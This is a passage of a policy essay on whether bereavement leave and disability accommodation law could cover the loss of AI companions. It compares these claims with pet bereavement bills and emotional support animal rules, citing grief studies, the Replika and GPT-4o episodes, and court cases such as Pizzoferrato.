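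New York's A791 concerns caring for a sick animal, although it is often grouped with these bills. Even the headline of the state bar association's report on it, *NYSBA CLE Focuses on Proposed Law on Animal Bereavement* (Andrus, 2026), suggests that it covers bereavement. BillTrack50 marked the bill dead in June 2026, while the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A791* still listed it as in committee that month. In November, 104.5 The Team's *What's In New York's Latest "Pet PTO" Bill?* said it would move through the Assembly in the coming months. That is unlikely, because the two-year session ends with 2026 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

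New York City's council has a similar proposal. An earlier version had 17 sponsors but expired without passing, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1089* (2024). Its author introduced a new version in January 2026, which intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 21* (2026) lists as in committee. Maryland tried a different approach in 2020 with a bill that would have let employees use their existing paid bereavement leave when a pet died. Employment Law Worldview reports that it failed in committee.

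The only American law of this kind to pass is very narrow, and its purpose has more to do with disability than with grief. Since 2015, the small Californian city of Emeryville has let employees use paid sick leave to care for a guide or service dog (Fisher Phillips, *The Dog Days of Sick Leave?*, 2024).

The Illinois bill would also have repeated a problem in property law, because it covered only a pet "owned by the employee". If Owen and Ruth's Labrador died, Owen could take leave because his name is on the receipt, but Ruth, who had walked the dog for six years, might have to go to work. The same rule would exclude most people with AI companions.

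### Other countries and voluntary policies

No country seems to have enacted a general right to leave after a pet's death. In 2022, the South Korean politician Lee Yong-sun proposed up to five days of leave for owners whose pet fell ill or died. The Straits Times' *Should workers get bereavement leave to mourn pets?* (2026) reports that he and nine colleagues withdrew the bill after it drew about 7,700 comments on the National Assembly's website, many of them calling it unfair to people without pets. Colombian legislators have repeatedly proposed a few days of paid leave, but none of their bills had passed by August 2025 (Rogers, *Paw & Order*, 2025). Taiwan's list of relatives for whom an employee can take leave does not include pets.

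Campaigners often mention a 2017 Italian case in which an academic at Rome's La Sapienza University won paid leave to look after her sick dog. Rogers points out that the case did not change any statute. It also concerned care for a living dog, so it would not help an owner whose dog had already died.

Some employers voluntarily give leave when a pet dies, usually a day or two. Lush Korea has offered one day since before 2020, and Lotte Department Store became the first major South Korean conglomerate to offer such leave in 2022. In the United States, Fisher Phillips names the hotel company Kimpton among employers with pet bereavement leave. Others offer ten hours to two weeks of "pawternity" leave for a new pet. A company in Hangzhou offers two paid days a year for looking after a pet, according to *宠物生病也能请带薪假了！杭州这家企业推出每年2天“宠物陪护假”* (陈, 2026).

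These employers' policies show that a day off after a pet dies is manageable, but many of the employers sell to pet owners or want a reputation for kindness, so a legal requirement might not be cheap for everyone else. A Taiwanese pet funeral company issues electronic obituaries that owners can show to their employers. 火報's *喪寵症候群受關注 悲傷如何影響工作？* (2026), a trade column that features the company, notes that these are not official death certificates and that each employer decides whether to accept them.

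### Why legislators have hesitated

Rogers lists the usual objections. Employers don't know how to check a claim, they fear that a rule for dogs will soon extend to parrots and reptiles, and each new reason for leave makes staffing harder to plan. Fisher Phillips adds that colleagues may resent covering for someone whose cat is ill.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to leave after a pet's death. The leave in Illinois's bill was unpaid, and employers could have asked for a vet's letter. The bill still made no recorded progress, although Illinois legislators have passed two pet custody laws. Unpaid leave after a close friend's death passed in California with no votes against it. Most people think of a friend's death as a bereavement, but legislators who treat a pet's death as one risk ridicule.

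Workers might also take leave more often for pets than for relatives, because a person has only a few close relatives, while someone who always keeps two dogs might mourn eight or ten in a working life. Illinois's cap of ten days a year would limit this leave, and so would a rule modeled on California's that allowed one designated animal every twelve months.

Attitudes vary with age. In a survey by the South Korean consulting firm PMI, reported by The Straits Times, about 72% of the youngest adults thought workers should get at least a day off when a pet dies. Among people born between 1955 and 1963, 36% said they did not understand taking time off for this at all. Support may grow as younger people replace older ones in the workforce, though people can change their minds once they have to cover for absent colleagues.

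Pet leave is no more unfair to people without pets than leave for a sibling's death is to only children, and few people would call that unfair. The difficulty of checking claims is also a weak objection to pet leave, since a vet can usually confirm a death in one sentence, but it is a much more serious objection to leave for the loss of an AI companion.

### Evidence on grief for pets

The best recent study of severe grief for pets is Hyland's *No pets allowed* (2026). He surveyed 975 British adults in March 2024, using quotas so that the sample resembled the population by sex, age, nation and income. About a third had lost a beloved pet. Among those who had lost both a pet and a person, 21% said the pet's death had distressed them more than any other.

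Hyland asked about symptoms of prolonged grief disorder, a psychiatric condition in which intense longing or preoccupation continues for more than six months and disrupts a person's life. The official manuals allow the diagnosis only after a human death, but Hyland applied the same criteria to whichever loss had distressed each person most. Among those who named a pet, 7.5% met the criteria, compared with 21.3% of those who named a child. The rate for pets was the lowest, but close to the rates for several kinds of human loss.

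The 7.5% is uncertain because only about 80 people can have named a pet, so it represents roughly six of them. People who had lost a pet were 1.27 times as likely to have the disorder as people who had not, but the margin of error ran from 0.84 to 1.93, so there may be no difference. *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief*, a review of the research, also warns that the sample was not random and that nobody has yet repeated the study elsewhere. It is reasonable to conclude that a pet's death can cause severe grief in a small minority of owners, but the size of that minority is uncertain.

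A Turkish study from October 2026 compared 102 people who had lost a pet with 205 who had lost a relative or friend. According to 火報's summary, the groups did not differ significantly in how severe their grief was. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether people need time off in the first week. Hyland measured grief that had lasted at least six months, which five days of leave will not cure. A 2025 survey by the RSPCA, the British animal charity, is more relevant. 火報 reports that about 70% of the survey's more than 2,800 respondents had found it hard to concentrate after a pet died, 66% had slept badly, and 28% had found it difficult to take time off or put aside other responsibilities. People who had grieved intensely were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are likely too high for pet owners in general.

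### Evidence on grief for AI companions

Researchers have studied grief for AI companions mainly through what users write online. The best-known case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, then removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and rejection, and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention lines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

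*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. In a second survey, users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, such as a favourite app or a car. The paper also compared forum posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health, which it likened to reactions to losing a partner.

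The comparison of posts is the strongest part of this work because it concerns a real loss that users had not chosen. But people who post in a Replika forum are likely to be unusually attached, and those who were upset had more reason to post that month. The surveys also asked people how they expected to feel, which is not always how they would feel.

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) extends the method to 19 occasions when a provider changed or withdrew a companion. It uses word lists to track expressions of grief, anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression and suicidal feeling in the relevant Reddit forums. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and one of the measures of grief rose immediately after such disruptions. Several reactions were worse when the change broke the continuity of the relationship or the provider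 gave users little help with the transition. These changes in forum language cannot show how many people were unable to work.

The evidence about GPT-4o's withdrawal is mostly users' testimony. One user in Lai's sample wrote to a companion called Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning. A user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described the companion "being ripped out of my arms". Wu found that 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, more than cited any other kind of reason.

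Nobody seems to have asked the people who lost GPT-4o the questions Hyland asked pet owners. Their testimony shows that some of them grieved intensely, but there is no rate to compare with his 7.5%. There are also no figures like the RSPCA's on concentration and sleep, which would be more useful to a legislator considering leave. Researchers could collect both by surveying users shortly before and after the next announced retirement of a model.

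### What would count as a death

Wu recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. Days later, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. Bereavement law has never needed a rule for a loss that is later reversed.

Several events in the history of Replika and GPT-4o could have counted as the death of a companion.

| Event | What users lost | What they still had |
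|---|---|---|
| Replika's change, February 2023 | Erotic role play, and for many users the personality they knew | The companion's name and the rest of the app |
| GPT-4o's first removal, August 2025 | The model, with no warning | Their past conversations, and within days the model itself if they paid |
| Switching between models, from September 2025 | GPT-4o's replies in some sensitive conversations | GPT-4o's replies the rest of the time |
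| GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | The model in the service where they used it | Their conversations, and versions of the model through the API |
| Removal of one API version, 17 February 2026 | The version that had followed ChatGPT's own updates | A fixed version from November 2024 |

Wu's account of the last event shows how hard it would be to give a single date. OpenAI has never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people were using in ChatGPT. A user who turned to the API after 17 February could still find an older version of GPT-4o.

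A law could let the user decide whether a companion has been lost. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people mourn when they feel their companion is no longer the same one, and *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* suggests that this happens when an update changes several of its most characteristic features at once. As one of Lai's users put it, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." That feeling may best explain why people grieve, but it would make a poor legal test, because two people could lose the same model on the same day and disagree about whether anyone had died. In an earlier study that Lai describes, some users of Soulmate, a companion app that had shut down, mourned a death, while others began rebuilding the companion on another service.

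Testing the model would also not show whether a user is grieving. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold and soulless, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, concludes that the models' empathy did not change. If that is right, users could be wrong about what had changed and still be grieving.

The most workable trigger would be a provider's permanent withdrawal of a model or character from the service where the employee used it, because a withdrawal has a date and usually a public announcement. If the provider later restored the companion, the employee could keep the leave she had taken but could not claim again for the same companion. This rule would exclude the Replika change, which caused some of the best-documented grief, because the app never withdrew the companions. It would also exclude the switching between models, which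 happened in the middle of conversations and had no single date.

### How an employer could check, and who would pay

An employer could confirm in a few seconds that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, but anyone with an account could use the same retirement notice to claim leave, including someone who had used the model only twice. A death certificate is more useful as proof because deaths are rare and the document names one person.

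The employer would therefore need evidence of the relationship, which California does not require for a chosen family member. A subscription receipt shows only that the employee paid. Her conversations with the companion would be far more convincing, but few people would give human resources two years of intimate messages to get five unpaid days off. Confidentiality rules would not help much, because the staff who would have to read the messages are the people most likely to embarrass her.

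Under existing law, the employee could instead ask a doctor to certify that she was unfit for work. Nance Schick, an employment lawyer whom Andrus quotes, says that American family leave does not cover mourning a pet, but that the owner's grief may cause a health condition that qualifies. She adds that most cases will not be serious enough. The same reasoning should apply to Ruth if losing her AI companion, Juno, made her ill. The doctor would assess her sleep, mood and ability to work, and would not have to decide whether Juno had died or had ever been alive.

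The other difficulty is who should pay for the leave. Most people accept that an employer should bear some of the cost of bereavement, though it is no more to blame for a relative's death than for a model's retirement. But a provider chooses when to retire a model and saves money by doing so. If 50,000 employees who earned $200 a day each took one paid day, as Missouri's bill would have allowed for a pet, their employers would pay $10 million because of a decision by OpenAI, which would pay nothing. If the leave were unpaid, the employees would lose the $10 million.

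Legislators could make the provider reimburse employers for the leave, but processing thousands of $200 claims would be clumsy, and the provider would learn from each claim which user had been too upset to work. A simpler rule would make providers announce early when they plan to withdraw a companion, so that employees could book time off in advance.

### Personal leave that asks for no reason

Fisher Phillips suggests that employers who don't want a pet policy remind staff that they can use holiday or other paid time off for any purpose. Some states require employers to offer such leave. Since 2024 most Illinois employers have had to provide up to 40 hours of paid leave a year for any reason, and they cannot ask what it is. Maine and Nevada have similar laws for larger employers. An Illinois worker whose dog dies can already take several days off with pay, more than SB 1670 would have given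 her.

A separate leave entitlement for the death of a pet still has some merit. The death is a definite event that a vet can certify, and the owner would not have to use days she was saving for a child's illness. A right to a short unpaid leave, limited to one animal a year, would cost employers little.

For AI companions, general leave is clearly better. Nobody has to define a death, prove a bond or show an employer private messages. Ruth could take a Friday off without telling her manager about Juno. General leave would also cover the Replika user whose companion had changed but not disappeared, and the one whose companion came back after a week. It would help employees whom the bereavement lists leave out, too, such as a British worker whose best friend has died.

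General leave has two drawbacks. It gives no public recognition to a loss, and recognition is what some users want most. Wu's table of demands has a category for ending stigma but none for time off work. The days are also limited, so a worker who has already used all 40 hours has none left when her AI companion is withdrawn. Adding a day or two to everyone's allowance would help her more than a special right she would have to explain to her employer.

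## Emotional support animals and disability claims for AI companions

A disabled person who wants an exception to a rule usually has to explain why she needs it, while a worker who takes general leave doesn't have to tell anyone about her AI companion. American landlords have had to let many disabled tenants keep animals in buildings that ban pets, and the #keep4o campaign used similar reasoning about GPT-4o. As of December 2026, there is no known court ruling or complaint to a disability rights agency over a request for an AI companion as a disability accommodation, so the animal cases are the best guide to how such a request would fare.

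### Service animals and emotional support animals

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is the main federal law against disability discrimination in public life. Its regulations define a service animal as a dog individually trained to do work or tasks for a person with a disability. Guide dogs qualify, as do dogs trained to interrupt their owners' panic attacks, and owners can do the training themselves. An emotional support animal helps a person with a disability through its presence, but the regulations do not count providing "emotional support, well-being, comfort, or companionship" as work or tasks.

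Whether an animal is an emotional support animal or a service animal depends on what it does, so two people with the same diagnosis can have different kinds. A dog that lies beside an anxious owner is an emotional support animal. If she trains it to press its weight against her when an anxiety attack begins, it is a service animal. In Illinois Lawyer Now's *The rapidly evolving world of service animals and emotional support animals* (2026), the disability lawyer William Goren writes that some people who came to him about an emotional support animal turned out, after a few questions, to have a service animal.

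A good deal depends on the answer, as the position in December 2026 shows.

| | Service animal | Emotional support animal |
|---|---|---|
| How it helps | Trained tasks linked to a disability | Its presence |
| Species | A dog, or sometimes a miniature horse; in housing, potentially others | Any |
| Shops, restaurants and hospitals | Must generally admit it | Can turn it away |
| Airlines | Must generally carry a trained dog | Can treat it as a pet |
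| Housing | Landlords must generally allow it, and federal officials pursue complaints | The tenant may have a right to keep it, but federal officials no longer pursue most complaints |
| Usual proof | Staff can ask whether she needs the dog because of a disability and what task it performs | A letter from a health professional |

### Wendy Pizzoferrato's two dogs

Emotional support animals have had the most protection in housing. The Fair Housing Act, which covers nearly all American homes, requires a landlord to make a reasonable accommodation that a person with a disability may need to have an equal opportunity to use and enjoy her home. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose fair housing office investigates complaints, explains this duty in *Assessing a Person’s Request to Have an Animal as a Reasonable Accommodation* (2020). A tenant has to show that she has a disability,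 that she needs the animal because of it, and that her request is reasonable. If the disability or the need isn't obvious, the landlord can ask for documents.

Wendy Pizzoferrato's case went wrong at almost all of these points. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's decision in *Commission on Human Rights & Opportunities ex rel. Pizzoferrato v. Mansions, LLC* (2026), she and her husband had two shih tzus and lived in a complex that charged a monthly pet fee. After learning that the complex waived the fee for emotional support animals, she saw a family therapist, Maurice LaPointe, who certified that she had moderate anxiety and that both dogs relieved it. The complex accepted his certificate.

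In 2019 the couple looked for somewhere cheaper and found Mansions, which banned pets. An employee told them all they needed was a doctor's note. Mansions' form had a blank for the patient's animal, "a ____", which LaPointe filled in with "shih tzu". Mansions approved the request, the couple signed a lease, and they gave notice on their old apartment. Then the employee noticed that the form mentioned one dog but the lease papers listed two.

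Mansions agreed to one dog. For the second, its director of operations wanted LaPointe to explain why Wendy needed two, citing scientific studies, and to state how often anxiety kept her from leaving home. The director also asked whether Wendy took the dogs to work. Wendy called this "vile and evil" and asked for her money back, and Mansions cancelled the lease.

Wendy's claim failed on the question of disability. The law treats a person as disabled if she has an impairment that substantially limits her life, if she has a record of one, or if others regard her as having one. The trial judge found only that Mansions had regarded Wendy as disabled. In March 2026 the state's highest court held that this was not enough for an accommodation, a point the commission suing on her behalf had conceded. A landlord who wrongly believes a tenant is disabled can still discriminate against her, but a tenant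 without a disability doesn't need an accommodation for one. The court therefore didn't decide whether Wendy needed the second shih tzu, which she had first asked about almost seven years earlier.

Lower courts had disagreed about that need. The trial judge was persuaded that each dog eased some of Wendy's symptoms and thought each was therefore necessary. An appeals court thought easing some symptoms wasn't enough to make a dog necessary. Federal judges in Louisiana and Mississippi have lately been even stricter, requiring that the accommodation be indispensable and not just helpful.

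Michaela Henderson, a tenant in Louisiana, had a nurse's letter saying that her dog relieved the symptoms of a mental disability. Her landlord allowed dogs for a $400 fee, and she asked for a waiver. In July 2025 the federal judge Sarah Vance accepted the letter but ruled against her, because Henderson needed the dog but not the waiver. Henderson had said she could pay in instalments, which the landlord had offered twice. Vance also found that Henderson had not shown that the waiver was reasonable. The fee was just under 3% of the rent over a fifteen-month lease, and there was no evidence that it fell more heavily on disabled tenants.

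*Hinckley v. City of Brandon*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, concerned a city ordinance that required enclosures for pit bulls. Nicole Hinckley kept two mixed-breed pit bulls as emotional support animals and did not want to build the enclosures, which would have been of little use because her dogs lived indoors. But she never said that she was unable to build them, and in March 2026 the judge denied her a preliminary injunction. According to Illinois Lawyer Now, he thought she was asking for better treatment than other pit bull owners received.

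Whether a request is reasonable depends mostly on the burden it places on the landlord. A HUD fact sheet lists the usual grounds for refusal: an undue financial and administrative burden, a fundamental alteration of the landlord's operations, or evidence that the particular animal is dangerous. A second shih tzu would seldom meet any of these, so most disputes are about need and documents.

### How federal protection grew and shrank

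The protection of emotional support animals in private housing grew out of a rule for public housing. In 2008 HUD exempted animals that assist or support disabled people from pet restrictions in public housing. Some judges applied the same reasoning to private landlords, and in 2013 HUD did too, writing in a notice that an assistance animal "is not a pet", whether it performs tasks or gives emotional support. Landlords generally had to admit such animals without a fee. The 2020 notice replaced the 2013 notice, kept its main rules and described the documents a landlord could request.

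Air travel moved in the opposite direction in January 2021, when a Department of Transportation rule issued the month before took effect. Airlines previously had to carry emotional support animals, but the new rule limited service animals to trained dogs and let airlines treat emotional support animals as pets. Lee's *The End of an Era* describes housing after that change as out of step with other sectors.

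HUD withdrew both of its notices on 17 September 2025. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Assessing a Person's Request to Have an Animal as a Reasonable Accommodation* reports that the department presented this as deregulation that would reduce the compliance burden. Trainor (2026), the head of HUD's fair housing office, confirmed the withdrawal in *Enforcement Guidance* on 22 May 2026. He wrote that his staff would now recommend charges over an animal only if it was individually trained to perform tasks directly related to the complainant's disability. The animal does not have to be a dog. Trainor also had all open cases about emotional support animals sent to one senior official for review.

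Trainor's main practical reason was that "an entire industry has emerged to convert pets into emotional support animals". He cited a company offering letters within 24 hours and a Facebook advertisement that began "Get Approved for Free Today". Multifamily Dive, an apartment industry publication, reports that certificates, registries and vests are also for sale. Trainor said that more than 20% of the office's fair housing complaints concerned untrained support animals, and that landlords who asked reasonable questions risked long investigations. He attached two complaints that the office had dismissed in April 2026, each more than two years after the tenant filed it. In one, the tenant had an online form letter supporting three animals. The other involved dozens of animals of several species. The property manager in that case said he had approved a chihuahua and charged pet rent because the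 tenant then added eight puppies and a cat.

The advertisements are good evidence that people sell letters, but the 20% is weaker evidence of abuse, since a complaint can also mean that a landlord broke the law. In East Hampton, New York, a housing authority refused a child's emotional support dog for 19 months because it wrongly believed that such animals could never qualify. Valenti (2026), in *Victim's family gets $82,500 settlement in fair LI housing case*, reports that the authority agreed in July 2026 to pay the family.

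Disability groups replied that HUD had abandoned people the Fair Housing Act still protects. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund points out in *An Enforcement Agency That Won't Enforce* that Congress has never put a training requirement in the Act and that no court has excluded emotional support animals from it. The group also says that a letter from a clinician who treats the tenant is much easier to defend than one from a website.

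DREDF's reading of the statute is more convincing than Trainor's. Trainor relied heavily on Vance's ruling against Henderson, but Vance accepted that letting a tenant keep an emotional support animal may be a reasonable accommodation. She rejected only the claim that the landlord had to waive this fee for this tenant. Trainor is more convincing when he says that HUD imposed its rules on landlords without public consultation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they need not give much weight to either the old notices or the new memo.

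His remedy also fits the problem badly. There is no official register of service dogs, and owners can train their dogs themselves, so a dishonest tenant can claim that her dog knows a task, while an honest tenant with an untrained cat has no such claim to make. If the problem is letters from strangers, HUD could have asked for letters from clinicians who know the tenant.

### What tenants can still do

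The Fair Housing Act has not changed. A tenant can still sue in federal or state court within two years, as Trainor acknowledged. His memo does not cover complaints under the ADA or Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which applies to bodies that receive federal money, including public housing authorities. State law is unaffected. California protects assistance animals whether or not they are trained, and the law firm Fredrikson notes that Minnesota requires no training either, though HUD's funding gives state agencies a reason to follow HUD's approach.

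A right to sue protects people less than an agency that investigates complaints for free. Blackwell and Williams (2026), in *HUD Announces Shift Away from Disability Discrimination Cases Involving Emotional Support Animals*, stress how hard litigation is for low-income tenants. A tenant facing a $25 monthly pet fee is unlikely to hire a lawyer to save $300 a year.

Landlords have received mixed messages. *HUD Rescinds Emotional Support Animal Guidance* (Calkins, Walz and Benson, 2026) suggests that they review their policies and record their reasons for each decision. This is notably cautious advice, given that Calkins has represented the National Apartment Association in court. LeadingAge's *HUD Narrows Fair Housing Act Interpretation of Assistance Animals* reports that HUD's own office for subsidised apartment buildings told owners in June to carry on as before for now.

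The East Hampton case adds to the confusion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* requires the housing authority to accept emotional support animals and bars it from requiring that they be trained, and the policy directs dissatisfied tenants to complain to HUD. Government lawyers signed the agreement in July 2026, two months after Trainor told HUD's staff to stop pursuing such complaints. They had probably drafted it earlier, because it sets a deadline of 30 June for the first progress report. No court seems to have ruled on the memo yet. HUD plans a regulation with public consultation but has given no date.

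### Do emotional support animals help?

Many people say that their animals help them, but there is little good research on untrained animals. IBTimes UK's *Trump's HUD Policy Reversal on Service Animals Could Force Thousands of Veterans* cites work from Purdue University on dogs for veterans. In a 2018 study there, Marguerite O'Haire and Kerri Rodriguez compared 75 veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder who had service dogs with 66 who were on a waiting list. The veterans with dogs had milder symptoms, but they had not received the dogs at random, and the dogs were trained.

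The Department of Veterans Affairs ran a more useful trial, which randomly assigned 227 veterans with the disorder to a service dog or an emotional support dog, and 181 of them received one. Over 18 months, the two groups did about equally well on overall disability and quality of life, but symptoms of the disorder improved somewhat more in the group with service dogs. This is mildly encouraging for emotional support dogs, but because every veteran was assigned a dog, the trial can't show how either group would have done without one.

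In the study that best fits the legal category, a team led by Janet Hoy-Gerlach at the University of Toledo followed only 11 adults with serious mental illness who adopted a shelter dog or cat as an emotional support animal. After a year, they were less depressed, anxious and lonely. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved without the animal.

Weak evidence about the average tenant doesn't defeat a particular tenant's claim, because the legal test is whether that tenant needs that animal. This makes her clinician's judgment very important. Because the test is about the individual, it was also unfair of Mansions to demand scientific papers. LaPointe was very unlikely to find a trial comparing one shih tzu with two.

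### A school, workplace or hospital that bans the device

For the user of an AI companion, a ban on phones is the closest equivalent to a no-pets rule. In both cases, someone else controls the place, the rule applies to everyone, and an exception may be only a small burden. Because Juno isn't an animal, the user would rely on the general duty to make reasonable changes for people with disabilities, and would not have to show that Juno fits the definition of a service animal.

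Suppose Ruth has panic disorder, and her AI companion, Juno, talks her through breathing exercises when an attack starts. Her employer makes staff leave their phones in lockers. An employer with at least 15 workers must accommodate a disability unless this would cause undue hardship, and it can ask for medical evidence. Ruth's doctor could describe the attacks and explain how she uses Juno to manage them. The employer might then let her keep her phone or go to the lockers whenever she needs to.

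The employer can choose between accommodations that work, so Ruth may not get the one she wants. It could offer a quiet room and an app with recorded breathing exercises. If these control the attacks as well as Juno does, her preference for Juno's company would not entitle her to more. The employer also has a better reason to refuse Juno if Ruth handles confidential files, because anything she types to Juno goes to the provider. A companion that runs entirely on her own device would remove most of that worry.

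Schools already make exceptions to phone bans, for instance for pupils with diabetes who check their blood sugar on their phones. A pupil with severe anxiety could ask for a similar exception to use an AI companion. If the companion is part of a general assistant, it could also write her essays, so the school could reasonably restrict her to a separate app or to set times, and exclude it from exams. The school might also prefer to offer her a counsellor.

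Most hospital patients can keep their phones, so disputes over AI companions are most likely on psychiatric wards. Staff there may worry about other patients' privacy or believe that the companion is making the patient worse. The patient may disagree, but the people deciding have at least examined her, unlike most landlords who decide on a tenant's request.

In all these places, the user would ask to bring something she already has. Disability regulations generally do not require businesses or public bodies to supply personal devices, so the hospital would not have to buy her a subscription.

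### A landlord with nothing to waive

Housing law has helped people with emotional support animals more than other areas of law have, but it would do almost nothing for people with AI companions. Ruth can talk to Juno, her AI companion, in any apartment without asking the landlord's permission or paying a deposit. Juno doesn't cause the problems an animal might, such as noise, scratched floors or frightened neighbours.

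There could be a few exceptions, such as a shelter or residential treatment centre that bans phones, or a university hall that blocks companion apps on its network. If the Fair Housing Act covers the building, a resident could ask for a change to the rule. She would have to show that she needs the companion because of a disability, as a tenant asking to keep a support dog would, and the manager could respond that the rule protects other residents. Such a request wouldn't help people who lost GPT-4o, because OpenAI retired the model and landlords can't bring it back.

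### A provider that retires the model

A disabled user who wants a retired model back has to make her claim against the provider. Under the ADA, a business open to the public must make reasonable changes to its policies when a disabled customer needs them to use its services. She would first have to show that the law applies to a chatbot. In 2015, the federal appeals court for California held that it did not apply to Netflix's streaming service because the service had no connection to a physical place. A judge in Massachusetts had ruled in 2012 that it did apply to Netflix. OpenAI is based in California and has no physical stores, so the user would want to sue elsewhere if she could.

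Next, Ruth would have to show that she needs the old model. The provider would offer her the new one, with her persona instructions and memories intact, much as Henderson's landlord offered instalments. Under the strict view of necessity, she would have to prove that the replacement does not adequately relieve her symptoms. Preferring GPT-4o would not be enough. The provider could cite *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, the clinical comparison that found no loss of empathy in later models, though an average across test conversations doesn't show whether one autistic user can follow the new model's style.

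Even if she proves her need, the provider can refuse a change that would "fundamentally alter" the nature of what it offers. The best-known case involved Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his leg, who wanted to ride in a cart at tournaments where the rules required players to walk. The PGA Tour argued that walking was part of the competition. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled for Martin. It held that the essence of golf was hitting the ball, and that a cart gave him no unfair advantage because he would still be more tired than the players who walked.

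Martin wanted an exception to a rule in a tournament that the PGA Tour was going to hold anyway. Whether a chatbot user is in a similar position depends on whether the provider still runs the model she wants. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, business and education customers kept it for a few more weeks, and a disabled subscriber could have asked for the same access. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that letting her use a model it was already running would change the nature of its service. It could still have objected that checking claims would take work, or that consumer use raised safety concerns.

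Disability regulations are much less helpful to a user after a provider shuts a model down everywhere, because the user is then asking the provider to keep making a product. A bookshop must let a blind customer in and help her find a book, but it does not have to stock books in Braille. By the same reasoning, a provider has to make the models it offers accessible but can decide which models to offer.

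Cost would matter too. Suppose keeping an old model running costs $3 million a year. If 300 people qualify, that is $10,000 each, and a court would probably call it an undue burden. If 30,000 qualify, it is $100 each, less than half the $240 a year that a $20 monthly subscription costs. But the provider would then be running a sizeable service that it had decided to end, which strengthens the fundamental alteration defence.

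People with far more obvious needs than AI companion users have had little success in keeping a product supported. More than 350 blind people around the world had retinal implants from Second Sight, which abandoned the technology around 2020 when it ran short of money. They could no longer rely on anyone to repair the devices in their eyes. If patients can lose support for an implant, a claim to a discontinued chatbot looks weak.

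More modest requests are more likely to succeed. A disabled user might ask for extra time before the provider retires the old model, a period of access to both models, or help setting up the new one to write in short, literal sentences. None of these would require the provider to keep the old model permanently. She could also ask to turn off automatic switching between models, which was a common complaint in the #keep4o survey. OpenAI would probably answer that it moves sensitive conversations to another model for users' safety, and a judge might be reluctant to overrule it, even though the change seems small.

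### Telling need from preference

A useful letter supporting a user's claim that she needs an AI companion would describe what the companion does for her, when she relies on it, what happens to her symptoms when she can't, and which alternatives she has tried. It should come from a clinician who was treating her before the dispute. A diagnosis alone would not show need, because many people with anxiety use ChatGPT for unrelated tasks, such as finding recipes. The therapists' approval that some users reported in the #keep4o survey would not be enough either, because a therapist can approve of a habit without thinking it necessary.

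Distress after losing an AI companion is also poor evidence, on its own, that the companion helped. Someone who cries for a week after losing GPT-4o was clearly attached to it, but that may be because it kept her well or because it had become her only company while her health got worse. A clinician would need to know how she was before she started using it, and whether she worked, slept and saw friends more or less once she had started.

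HUD's individual training test would not help separate these cases. Training a dog takes months, so an owner who has done it has shown some commitment. But Ruth can tell Juno in one sentence to remind her about her medication and to lead a breathing exercise whenever she mentions panic. Juno would then perform tasks much like those of a psychiatric service dog, and so would any other companion given the same instruction.

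Software allows a kind of test that animals don't. A clinician could load Ruth's persona instructions and memories into both the old model and the new one and have her use them in alternate weeks, without telling her which was which. Each week she would fill in a standard anxiety questionnaire. If her scores over eight weeks were much the same with both models, she probably wants the old one but doesn't need it. If they were reliably worse with the new one, she would have better evidence of need than almost any owner of a support animal has had. She might recognise the old model by its style, though, and eight weeks of one person's scores could mislead. The test would also be possible only if the provider gave enough notice before withdrawing the old model.

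### Whether people would sell letters

Any rule that gave real advantages to people with a letter would probably create a market in letters. Pizzoferrato went to see LaPointe after learning that a certificate would end her pet fees. Her case shows that even a modest saving can lead people to look for a letter, though it doesn't mean she invented her anxiety. A teenager who could keep her phone in class by producing a letter would have a stronger incentive than most tenants. If one in ten of the 21,000 people who signed the petition for GPT-4o had bought a letter, OpenAI would have had 2,100 requests to assess in two weeks.

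The letters would be easy to produce, since a chatbot could help users write them. A landlord can see how many dogs a tenant has, but a provider would have to judge strangers' mental health from paperwork. If the provider asked for more evidence, users would have to give medical records to the company that already holds their private conversations. East Hampton's policy offers a reasonable compromise. The housing authority can ask for a statement from a professional with personal knowledge of the tenant, but it can't demand an interview with the professional or details about the disability that it doesn't need.

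Legislators could also require the professional to have known the patient for some time. Since 2022, California has generally required a clinician to have a relationship of at least 30 days with a client before writing a letter for an emotional support dog. That rules out letters issued within 24 hours, but it delays people who need help quickly and can't easily get an appointment. Under such a rule, a GPT-4o user without a regular therapist could not have qualified before the model's retirement.

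The surest way to prevent a trade in disability letters is to give everyone what a letter would entitle them to, where that is feasible. A school that wants to ban phones can't do this. An AI provider can give all users advance notice of model changes, overlapping access to old and new models, and tools for exporting memories. Disabled users would then get these without having to tell the provider that they are disabled.

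## How an AI companion differs from an animal in ways that matter to law

A rule made for pets can work for AI companions only if the two are alike in the respect the rule depends on. They differ in at least four ways that could matter: an animal can suffer, no company controls it after the sale, its affection is not a product feature, and it can't be copied. Each difference undermines some claims but not others.

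### Whether the companion can suffer

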